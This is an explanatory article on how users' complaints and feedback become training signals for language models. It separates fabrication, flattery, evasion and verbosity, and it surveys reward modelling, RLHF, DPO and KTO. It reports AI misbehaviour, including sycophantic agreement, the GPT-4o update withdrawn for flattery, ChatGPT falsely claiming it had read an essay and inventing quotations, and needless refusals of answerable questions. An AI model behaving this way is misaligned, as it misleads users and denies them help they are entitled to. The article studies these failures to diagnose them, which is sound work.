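# How users' complaints merge different AI failures, and what feedback-driven training learns from them

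## How a complaint becomes a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn first by predicting text and later from feedback on their answers. Developers collect judgements of which answers are good or bad, then adjust the model to produce more of the good kind. Some judgements come from paid workers and others from users, who press a thumbs-down button, type "wrong" or complain in public.

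A user who complains usually has a particular fault in mind, but the training signal may record only that the answer was bad. Four faults account for many of these complaints. Fabrication, which many people call hallucination, is stating something false or unsupported as fact. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is praise or agreement that the facts don't support, given to please the user. Evasion is failing to give an answer that the model could and should have given. Verbosity is length that adds nothing the user needs. These faults need different remedies, so a developer who receives the same signal for all of them has to guess which remedy to apply.

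Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she may stop paying rent until her landlord repairs the boiler. The answer opens by praising her for standing up for herself, cites a nonexistent section of a housing act, runs to six paragraphs and never says whether she may stop paying. She may have noticed only one of these four faults.

### What each channel carries

The easiest way for a user to complain is to press thumbs-down, which attaches a single bit to a single answer. The company usually receives the conversation too. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a thumbs-up or thumbs-down even when the user has opted out of training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the user's ID before using it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* If people who have turned off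 the saving of their activity send feedback to Google, it also collects their last 24 hours of chats, and specially trained staff review the material, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The company therefore often has enough to work out what went wrong, but it lacks the user's own account of the problem.

Some products ask for that account. After the thumbs-down they show a reason menu, a short list of causes, and perhaps a box for free text. The company chose the menu's categories beforehand, so a tenant annoyed at the missing yes or no has to pick the closest one. In the box she can identify an error precisely, for example by writing "there is no such section".

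She may also ignore the buttons and keep typing. Her follow-up message stays in the chat log whether or not she thinks of it as feedback. She might identify the fabrication, as in "That act has no section 40B", or write only "Wrong, try again", which could refer to the fabrication, the evasion or a misread question.

Users also react through actions. A programmer who dislikes what a coding assistant wrote can undo the edit, and the software can log that. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, points out that politeness doesn't mask actions, since someone who politely gives up on a shopping assistant still buys nothing. Some consequences, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking, appear only after a delay. Undoing an edit shows dissatisfaction that a polite comment might hide, but it gives no more of a reason than a thumbs-down does.

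The tenant's last option is to post a screenshot on social media. This may be the most detailed complaint, but it has the weakest connection to training because the post isn't in the company's logs. Someone at the company has to see it, find or recreate the conversation, and decide what to do.

### From a reaction to data

The simplest way to use a reaction is as a yes-or-no label. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta experimented with five signals: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, gave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or wrote feedback. For most signals, it trained a classifier, a model that reads the conversation and the answer and estimates the probability of that reaction. Each logged answer is labelled 1 if the reaction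 occurred and 0 if it did not. The paper describes a thumbs-down as marking a response that is "poor quality, inaccurate, or unhelpful", so the label merges several failures by definition.

A 0 is harder to interpret than a 1. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats an observed reaction, such as copying an answer, as depending on both what the user thought of the answer and whether the user acted at all. If the tenant is unhappy with the answer but closes the window without pressing anything, she is recorded as a 0 in the thumbs-down data, just as she would be if she were delighted.

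The other common form is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the preferred one. A complaint about a single answer supplies only one of the two, so the other has to be produced separately. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to do this for a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 first checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, which included "factual error", "insufficient detail" and "style". About one in eight multi-turn conversations contained any such sign. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to fit the summary. The new answer was labelled as preferred and the one that had drawn the complaint as rejected. The process yielded 20,281 examples.

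Two of these steps rest on a model's guess. GPT-4's judgements of whether users were dissatisfied agreed only moderately with those of human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the experts did not agree much better with one another. The user also never saw the "preferred" answer. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 500 sampled pairs against summaries of what the users wanted, and it picked a little over 70% of the answers that GPT-4 had written as the better match.

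The rewritten answer to the tenant would probably drop the invented section. It would probably also be shorter, less gushing and more direct. The dataset keeps the written summary of her wishes with the pair of answers, but the standard training formulas use only the prompt, the two answers and which one was preferred, not the reason for the preference.

### The reward model

A reward model condenses many such comparisons into a score. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its output layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. They fit the numbers with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer 1 has score r₁ and answer 2 has score r₂, then

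P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%.

Suppose a reward model early in its training scores the tenant's original answer at 2.0 and the rewrite at 0.5. With the rewrite as answer 1, the difference is −1.5, and the formula gives the rewrite a probability of winning of 1 / (1 + e^1.5) = 0.182, or about 18%. The data labels the rewrite as the winner. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, here 1.70. Training adjusts the model to shrink that penalty, which raises the rewrite's score and lowers the original's. If the two scores end up swapped, the difference is +1.5, the probability is 82% and the penalty is 0.20.

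The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so 102.0 and 100.5 would have given the same result. A score therefore means something only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt. Each score also combines many factors. In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the labeller's psychology and the interface they used.

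### Training on the score

The developer can now train the chatbot itself by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a score. When the score comes from a reward model built from people's judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop: the model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The reward model can rate new responses without anyone having to read them, and it applies whatever it learned from past comparisons, right or wrong, to every prompt in training.

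Without a constraint, this process would drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it started with. A setting called β sets the penalty's weight. The reward model is accurate only on answers somewhat like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the chatbot's answers within that range.

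Some methods skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same penalised objective and shows that, at its best solution, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is how likely the trained model is to give the answer, divided by how likely the starting model was to give it. The prompt term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because both answers share it. The developer can therefore replace the reward scores with the scaled log-ratios and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, which still record only which answer won.

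A thumbs-down rates a single answer, which makes it hard to use in methods that need pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each answer. The method borrows from prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses against a reference point. KTO values an answer's log-ratio against a baseline and lets the developer weight good and bad examples differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into single examples and found that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also worked with up to 90% fewer desirable examples, which is useful when one kind of feedback is scarce.

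A more recent method uses no labels. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and measure how the probability of each word in its earlier answer changes. Training then lowers the probability of words that became less likely and raises the probability of words that became more likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a yes or a no, receives a full sentence, and objects that only yes or no would do. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Of the methods here, this one makes the most use of a complaint's wording, so it should get much less out of "wrong, try again", where the model has to supply the reason itself.

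### Paid annotators and volunteering users

Most of these methods were developed with annotators, people whom a company pays to judge answers under written guidelines. Unlike a user, an annotator typically sees two answers side by side and has to choose between them, sometimes on a graded scale. Nie and colleagues also had annotators answer set questions about an answer and rewrite poor ones. They kept two of the questions throughout because these covered the most frequent failures: whether the model refused something it should have answered, and whether the response was a repetitive template. An annotator can therefore give a reason along with the verdict, if the company asks for one.

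Annotators disagree even with guidelines. In one of Meta's experiments, three annotators compared how engaging the two answers in each pair were. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised a reward model's accuracy from about 67% to 71%. When accuracy was measured against one randomly chosen annotator's judgment instead, it stayed at about 59%. Engagement is especially subjective, so annotators might agree more about factual accuracy.

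Users see one answer, to their own question, and react if they feel like it. They know what they wanted, whereas an annotator has to imagine it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly on heart reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they argue that expert annotators' judgements may not match the priorities of everyday users, but concede that user feedback is sparse, usually binary and occasionally adversarial. Users also can't always tell whether they got what they wanted. The tenant can tell that the answer was long, but she may not know that the cited section is invented. *Learning through Discernment* therefore recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user can check the result. Lambert considers it an open question whether labels from paid work carry over to end users at all.

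Training pipelines often combine the two sources. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, judge whether responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. At Meta, Nie and colleagues made annotators' preferences the main reward because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. They used only two of their user-signal models, the ones for continuing the chat and giving a thumbs-up, and only to help select examples for the model to imitate. They call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

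### What companies have confirmed

OpenAI confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered people. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, routinely trains on its users' behaviour. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified example in which the reward is 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggested piece of code, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion below that. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor also turns user responses into rewards for Composer, its coding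 agent, and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

Companies also use the same signals to compare models, so a complaint can influence which model people get even if no model ever trains on it. In an A/B test, a random share of users gets the new model and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in these tests. It has said that it launched GPT-4o because of positive signals from test users, despite the doubts of some expert testers. For Composer 1.5, Cursor's measures included how often the agent's edits stayed in the code (up 2.28%) and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up (down 3.13%).

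Little else is public. The Anthropic and Google pages describe what the companies may do with feedback, not what they did for any given model. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its developer tool, groups ratings, written comments and preference votes under one heading, with one broad purpose. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update doesn't give the weight of the thumbs data. It also doesn't mention reason menus or written comments, so a tenant who wrote "there is no such section" cannot tell whether her comment had any effect beyond that of her thumbs-down.

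## Fabrication, flattery, evasion and verbosity told apart

The answer the tenant received had all four faults, and each takes a different check to confirm. To confirm fabrication, someone has to look up the housing act. To confirm flattery, they have to ask the question again with a different opinion attached. For evasion, they have to find out whether the model could have said yes or no, and for verbosity, how much of the text the tenant could do without. Each fault also comes in several kinds, which can need different remedies.

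| Failure | Kind | What the tenant might see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Invented fact | A section of the act that doesn't exist | Look up the law, or admit to not knowing it |
| Fabrication | Unfaithful summary | A summary of her lease with a clause the lease lacks | Check each statement against the lease |
| Flattery | Praise | "What a brave, intelligent decision" | Make praise depend on merit |
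| Flattery | Agreement with a false claim | "Yes, you can stop paying", because she said she could | Train on questions where the user's opinion varies and the right answer doesn't |
| Evasion | Policy refusal | "I can't discuss legal matters", when the rule doesn't cover her question | Clarify or narrow the rule |
| Evasion | Abstention | "I don't know", when the model does | Improve the model's estimates of its own confidence |
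| Evasion | Vagueness | "It depends on several factors" | Reward definite answers |
| Evasion | Needless question | "Which country are you in?", after she has said | Train the model to use what she has already supplied |
| Verbosity | Padding | Her question, restated twice | Cut it |
| Verbosity | Unwanted detail | A history of tenancy law | Fit the detail to the question |

### Fabrication

Identifying an invented fact requires checking it against the real world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

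Checking whether a summary is faithful to its document can give a different result from checking it against the facts. Suppose a tenant's lease doesn't mention repairs, but the summary says the lease requires the landlord to make them. The law may well require him to, but the summary is still unfaithful because the lease has no such clause.

Fabrication includes unsupported statements as well as false ones, so a lucky guess counts. A model that picks birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries, and the correct date will have no better basis than the others. Fact-checking that date would not reveal the guess, but asking the question several times may, because a model that is guessing often gives a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did.

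A user can notice a fabrication only if they already know the fact or have some reason to look it up. A precise section number gives the tenant less reason to check.

The remedy depends partly on whether the model had better information than it used. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, separate honest mistakes from claims made without regard to truth. They use a multiple-choice question to measure the probability the model assigns to a statement being true, then correlate that probability with what the model claims when it talks to a user. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation. An index near 0 means the claims track the model's own estimates (or systematically invert them, which would be lying), while an index near 1 means the claims have little to do with the estimates. A search tool should help a model that makes honest mistakes, but it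 will do much less for one whose claims don't reflect the information it already has.

### Flattery

Unwarranted praise or agreement counts as flattery only if the model gives it to please the user, and a single answer rarely reveals that. The test is to change the user's stated view, keep everything else fixed and see whether the answer changes too. The tenant could ask her question once with "I'm sure I'm allowed to" and once with "I assume I'm not allowed to", and if the verdict changes, her stated opinion caused the change.

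Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, call a model's agreement with a user's claim genuine if the claim is correct and sycophantic if it isn't. In their example of sycophantic agreement, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model repeats it. They count only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no view, because otherwise the model may agree only because it can't do the subtraction. A full test therefore needs three versions of each question, with a correct claim, an incorrect claim and no claim.

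Many questions have no y\*. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) covers these by looking for a change of position. The model takes a neutral stance on the user's opinion, the user pushes back, and the model then endorses the opinion as its own. In the factual version, the model corrects a false claim and then accepts it under pressure. A change of position is flattery only if the user has added nothing but insistence. If the tenant replies with the text of a statute, the model ought to reconsider.

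Praise needs a different comparison because it may contain no view to reverse. One could submit a strong essay and a weak one and compare the compliments. Vennemeyer and colleagues instead counted exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are fantastic", whether or not the user had earned it, so their measure is closer to one of gushing than of undeserved praise.

Users can see praise, though they have to judge their own work to know whether it is deserved. False agreement is much harder to notice. The tenant would need to know either the law or how the model would have answered someone who held the opposite view, but she sees only the answer to her own message. Giving the model more facts won't fix this kind of flattery, because a model that correctly answers a neutral version of the question already has them.

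### Evasion

A model may have a valid reason not to answer, in which case it isn't evading the question. In a policy refusal, the model shouldn't answer because a rule forbids the content, and in an abstention, it can't answer because it lacks the knowledge. Either is a failure only when the reason doesn't apply. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), an early taxonomy of refusals, bases its categories on the same distinction.

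*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses pairs of similar questions, only one of which gives the model a reason to hold back. The model should abstain when asked "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" because the book doesn't exist, but it should answer the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. It should refuse to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock but not one on drafting a meal plan. A third reason is ambiguity. More than one film is called *Casino Royale*, so a model asked when it came out may reasonably ask which one the user means. If the user wrote "the 2006 film", the model doesn't need to ask.

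They then compute how often the model declines questions it should decline and how often it declines questions it should answer. Evasion shows up only in the second rate. A model that declined everything would score perfectly on the first.

Establishing evasion in a single conversation takes a different step for each kind:

- For a policy refusal, someone has to find the rule and decide whether it covers the request.
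- For an abstention, they can put the question in other forms, such as multiple choice, and see whether the right answer comes out reliably.
- For a vague answer, they can press for a yes or a no.
- For a clarifying question, they can supply each plausible reply. If the final answer is the same every time, the model didn't need to ask.

The reason a model gives for refusing is poor evidence of why it refused. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), another taxonomy of refusals, treats the stated reason separately from the wording and includes refusals that rest on "a claimed lack of capability". A model that says "I'm unable to help with that" may be following a policy. The taxonomy also has a class for implicit non-compliance, in which no phrase admits that the model hasn't done what the user asked, but the reader can infer it. Many vague answers belong to this class.

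The tenant needs no legal knowledge to see that she didn't get a yes or a no. To know that this was a failure, she would have to know whether the model had the information to answer and whether its rules allowed it to, and she probably knows neither. Her complaint is good evidence that an answer is missing but weak evidence of the reason. The remedy depends on the reason, because loosening a rule won't help if the model lacks the information, and adding a search tool won't help if a rule forbids the answer.

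### Verbosity

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call a response verbose if it could convey the same meaning in fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This suggests a simple test for padding, which is whether text can be deleted without losing meaning.

This version of the test misses unwanted detail, because deleting it does lose information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, and their example for length is about the benefits of exercise. The short answer names three benefits in ten words. The long one is mostly inflated phrasing, but it also mentions jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. The thirty-minute figure could help someone planning a routine, but not someone who wanted a list of benefits.

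The user is therefore a better, though imperfect, judge of verbosity than of the other failures. The tenant wants a yes or a no and may resent a paragraph warning that her landlord could evict her for arrears, even though she needs it. A passage is worth keeping if she might act differently without it. Padding can always be cut, but cutting unwanted detail requires a judgement about the particular user. A general push towards brevity could remove the warning along with the history of tenancy law.

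### Hard and mixed cases

Suppose the tenant writes that a broken boiler cancels the rent, and the model agrees, although this is false where she lives. The answer is a fabrication because it states something false as fact. It is also flattery if the model gets a neutral version of the question right, because its answer then changed to match her opinion. If the model gets the neutral version wrong in the same way, her opinion played no part and the answer is only a fabrication. She would see the same sentence in both cases and would probably make the same complaint. However, the first case calls for training against deference, while the model in the second case needs better information about housing law.

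A long answer can hide that it commits to nothing. Six paragraphs on the duties of landlords and tenants may shrink to "it depends" once someone cuts everything irrelevant to the question. If the model gives a correct "no" when pressed, the original was both verbose and evasive, and shortening it would only have produced a short evasion. If the model can only guess when pressed, it had no answer to withhold, so the six paragraphs were verbose but not evasive, and it should have said "I don't know" instead. Short answers can also be vague. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the example of a single sentence saying that exercise helps with weight, "supports health, and enhances well-being".

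A justified "I don't know" is not one of the four failures, even if it disappoints the user, and neither is a kind tone around a correct verdict. In "That sounds miserable, and I'm sorry, but you still have to pay", the sympathy makes no claim about the merits of her plan, and the verdict would be the same if she had expected to pay. At worst, the sympathy is padding. If the assistant had called her plan brilliant before rejecting it, that would be flattery by praise but not by agreement.

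Some misleading answers don't fit these four categories well. Liang and colleagues use the term "paltering" for literally true statements that mislead, such as a remark about an investment fund's strong past returns that leaves out its high risks. If the user asked about risk, this is evasion. If the user didn't ask, the answer still misleads without being false, flattering, evasive or wordy. Kalai and colleagues describe a different gap, in which a user who means landlines asks about phones and gets a correct answer about mobiles. The user may well call the answer wrong, but the fault is a misunderstanding.

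A conversation can move from one kind of failure to another between messages. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, analyse a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. She sent a link, and ChatGPT called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. This was flattery, and it also falsely implied that ChatGPT had read the essay. When she grew suspicious, it replied that it was reading every word and quoted lines that weren't in the piece. She objected that she hadn't written those lines, which was a complaint about the fabrication, not the praise. ChatGPT then told her, correctly, that she was right to be frustrated, but its explanation still falsely implied that it had read some of the other essays.

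### Does a shared cause make them one failure?

The best argument against separating the four failures is that they may share the same few causes. If so, a developer could address those causes and worry less about which failure a user had noticed.

Kalai and colleagues blame fabrication on the way developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The argument extends beyond fabrication, since a model that has learned always to answer might also adopt the user's opinion when it has none of its own, or list several answers to raise the chance that one is right.

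Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and earlier on questions with very short correct answers. They asked for the briefest possible reply and counted anything over three tokens as verbose. Verbose replies contained about 12 percentage points less of the correct answer on average, and the models were less certain when they gave them. But two of the five types of verbosity they describe look like other failures. "It is very large", in reply to a question about the size of a dataset, is vague. "Pig, donkey, rabbit", in reply to a question about a story in which teenagers have to wear bunny costumes, is a series of guesses. Some of the link between length and error therefore comes from what they counted as verbose. They also regard length and accuracy as naturally independent and want to separate them, which gives little support for treating them as one problem.

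A more ambitious version of the argument places the common cause inside the model. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that they could predict whether an answer would be hallucinated from the activity of fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons, its basic computing units. They then multiplied these neurons' activity by up to three. In six models, this generally made the model more likely to accept false premises and misleading context, give in to users' mistaken objections, and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, inventing the housing act and agreeing with the tenant are the same behaviour.

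Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked part of this on two small models. The selected neurons again predicted hallucination. In one model, though, 19 of the 22 selected neurons were closely correlated with neurons the method hadn't selected, so it could have chosen others almost as well. Silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions slightly, by 2.4 percentage points. The scoring rule counted explicit refusals as wrong, so part of the drop may be extra caution. They didn't test flattery, so the claim of a common cause rests on the original experiment alone.

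Liang and colleagues use the broadest category, bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech indifferent to truth. They include hallucination, flattery, vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric in it. They tested older Llama models in a simulated shop, before and after reinforcement learning aimed at immediate user satisfaction. After the training, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more common. This is good evidence that one incentive can contribute to several failures.

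It doesn't follow that they are one failure. For a developer reading complaints, what matters is whether one remedy would fix them all, and the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose would not. They would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects to gain 0.5 points by answering, and one that is 80% sure expects to lose 1. This gives the model a reason to stop guessing. It gives no reason to drop the compliments or the four spare paragraphs.

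Fabrication can also result from facts being rare in the training text, a cause that doesn't obviously apply to flattery, evasion or verbosity. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Those errors would remain even if a developer removed every incentive to please users.

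The forms of bullshit also differ in how much harm they do. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each one worsened people's purchases after the satisfaction training in the simulated shop, with the other forms held constant. Paltering did the most harm, followed by unverified claims, while vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric did no detectable harm.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that try to change one behaviour at a time. Vennemeyer and colleagues took the average difference in a model's internal activity between responses with and without a behaviour. This difference, called a direction, is a list of numbers that researchers can add to the activity while the model runs to strengthen the behaviour, or subtract to weaken it. In the model's early layers, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1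 means the same direction, 0 unrelated). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout the layers. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement increased that behaviour but barely changed praise or genuine agreement. The other two directions were similarly selective, and the pattern held in two more models. A developer can therefore adjust two parts of flattery, sycophantic agreement and praise, separately.

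Factual and opinion flattery are more distinct in some models than in others. Baez and colleagues compared the directions for the two in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found a similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Using separate directions in Llama gave a modest improvement, cutting factual flattery to 9% and opinion flattery to 7%, compared with 11% and 14% with one combined direction. In Gemma, a developer who merged the two subtypes would probably lose little.

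These experiments intervene on a running model, whereas feedback training adjusts the model's weights to raise a score. Even though the experiments can change two behaviours separately, a thumbs-down may also change behaviours other than the one the user disliked.

The behaviours also seem to differ in how long they last, though this evidence is weaker. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) added the probability that a behaviour continues into the next turn to the probability that its absence continues, so a total of 1 means no carry-over. Refusal scored almost 1.6, flattery between 1.14 and 1.33, and hallucination about 1.12. However, each behaviour had its own datasets, and similar questions followed one another, so the questions may explain some of the difference.

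Policy refusal and abstention also overlap heavily inside models. Son, Kim and colleagues compared the two using 213 sets of closely matched prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026). The directions for the two had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. A classifier trained to recognise prompts that call for a policy refusal also recognised those that call for abstention 80% to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on abstention recognised policy-refusal prompts only 58% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Signals specific to each kind appeared mainly in the later layers. The researchers infer that a model computes the decision to refuse first and the grounds for it afterwards.

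Intervention experiments also suggest that different kinds of refusal share a mechanism. Itai and colleagues found that steering a model along the direction for one reason to decline also affected how often it declined for the other reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them behaved like "a single control knob". This shared mechanism makes it more important to distinguish between the reasons a model declines. If users complain about needless policy refusals and the developer trains the model to refuse less, it may also become less willing to say "I don't know".

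## Four ways a complaint can merge different failures

A developer can avoid that side effect only if the complaints show which kind of refusal users objected to. Often they don't, because users might have complained in the same way about a different fault. A signal merges two failures when it is about as likely to follow one as the other, so receiving it barely changes the odds of which one occurred.

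The table gives invented figures for how often users might react in three ways to an answer with exactly one fault.

| Reaction | Fabrication | Flattery | Evasion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down, no comment | 4% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| "You didn't answer my question" | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| None | 94% | 98% | 90% | 95% |

Suppose the developer has read a sample of bad answers and found two fabrications for every evasion. If those are the only two possibilities for the next bad answer, the odds of evasion against fabrication start at 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. Bayes' rule then gives

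odds after the reaction = odds before × P(reaction | evasion) / P(reaction | fabrication)

A bare thumbs-down multiplies the odds of evasion by 5/4, which makes them 5 to 8 and raises the probability to only 38%. The comment "You didn't answer my question" multiplies the same starting odds by 3/0.1, or 30, which makes them 15 to 1, a probability of 94%.

How much a complaint merges two failures depends on which two the developer is trying to tell apart. With these figures, a thumbs-down hardly helps distinguish evasion from fabrication, but it is five times as likely after evasion as after flattery. The developer can learn almost nothing from the absence of a reaction, since most users would also say nothing about a good answer.

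A complaint can lose the distinction in four ways:

- Pooling: the channel offers one response for every fault, as a thumbs-down button does.
- Misnaming: the user chooses a word that belongs to a different fault. People say "hallucination" for any error, or "lazy" for both short answers and refusals.
- Misattribution: the user describes the behaviour correctly but blames the wrong cause.
- Silence: the failure draws no complaint.

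A longer menu of reasons could reduce pooling, but a user who misidentifies the fault will still pick the wrong item, and no menu helps with a failure that nobody reports. All four ways of merging failures appeared in public criticism of ChatGPT and Claude between 2023 and 2026, and in several cases later tests or company investigations found at least part of the cause.

### Many grievances, one hashtag

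In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025), users complained that answers had become shorter and less engaging, that the model was slow, and that even paying subscribers could send fewer prompts. Many rallied under the hashtag #Keep4o.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) measured the reaction to GPT-5's release in a collection of 668,000 Reddit posts about AI chatbots. The share of negative posts about OpenAI's models rose by 10.3 percentage points after the release and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5, the sharpest negative shift for any OpenAI release. Like thumbs-down ratings, these figures alone show that users were dissatisfied but not why.

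They also sorted the posts by theme. Complaints about removed features and forced upgrades rose, and so did complaints that the model performed worse and behaved inconsistently. The two kinds of complaint need different responses. Within a day or so, OpenAI promised to let paying users keep GPT-4o, which addressed the removal but didn't help users whose coding routine GPT-5 had broken.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found a similar mixture of complaints in 1,482 posts. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o and called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Others disliked GPT-5's manner, which one user described as "ignoring user emotions". A third group objected mainly to losing the choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) counted a larger set of posts from the #Keep4o movement and found that about a fifth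 of those that fitted any theme concerned the campaign itself or users' rights. A developer who treated every #Keep4o post as a judgment of GPT-5's answers would have misread many of them.

### "Dumber" and "colder"

By mid-2023, many heavy users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared its March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, and their results seemed to confirm this. The share of the model's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

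The coding result reflected a change in format. The June version of GPT-4 had started wrapping its programs in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code only, and the automatic judge rejected them. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, compared with 52% in March. A user who complained that GPT-4 could no longer code would have named the wrong fault, because its code had improved but it had stopped following the instruction to return only code.

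The result for prime numbers caused more argument. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the original test had used only primes. When they tried 500 composites, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. On their reading, both versions were guessing, and only the favoured guess had changed. They distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does with a given prompt. Fine-tuning, the training that follows the main run, can change behaviour a great deal while capability stays about the same.

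Chen and colleagues later added composites to their own test, and the March version still scored 84%, so it wasn't only guessing "prime". The results may have disagreed because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small factors, which are the easy ones. But much of the gap between March and June came from the instruction to think step by step. The March version followed it and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version didn't follow it and wrote about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 60% and the June version 51%.

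"Lazy" would have described this better than "dumber", but it would also have fit the June version's refusals. That version directly answered 5% of a set of sensitive questions, down from 21%, and gave an opinion on fewer than a quarter of survey questions, down from 98%. To reverse these changes, a developer would have had to work on instruction-following for the short answers and on policy for the refusals.

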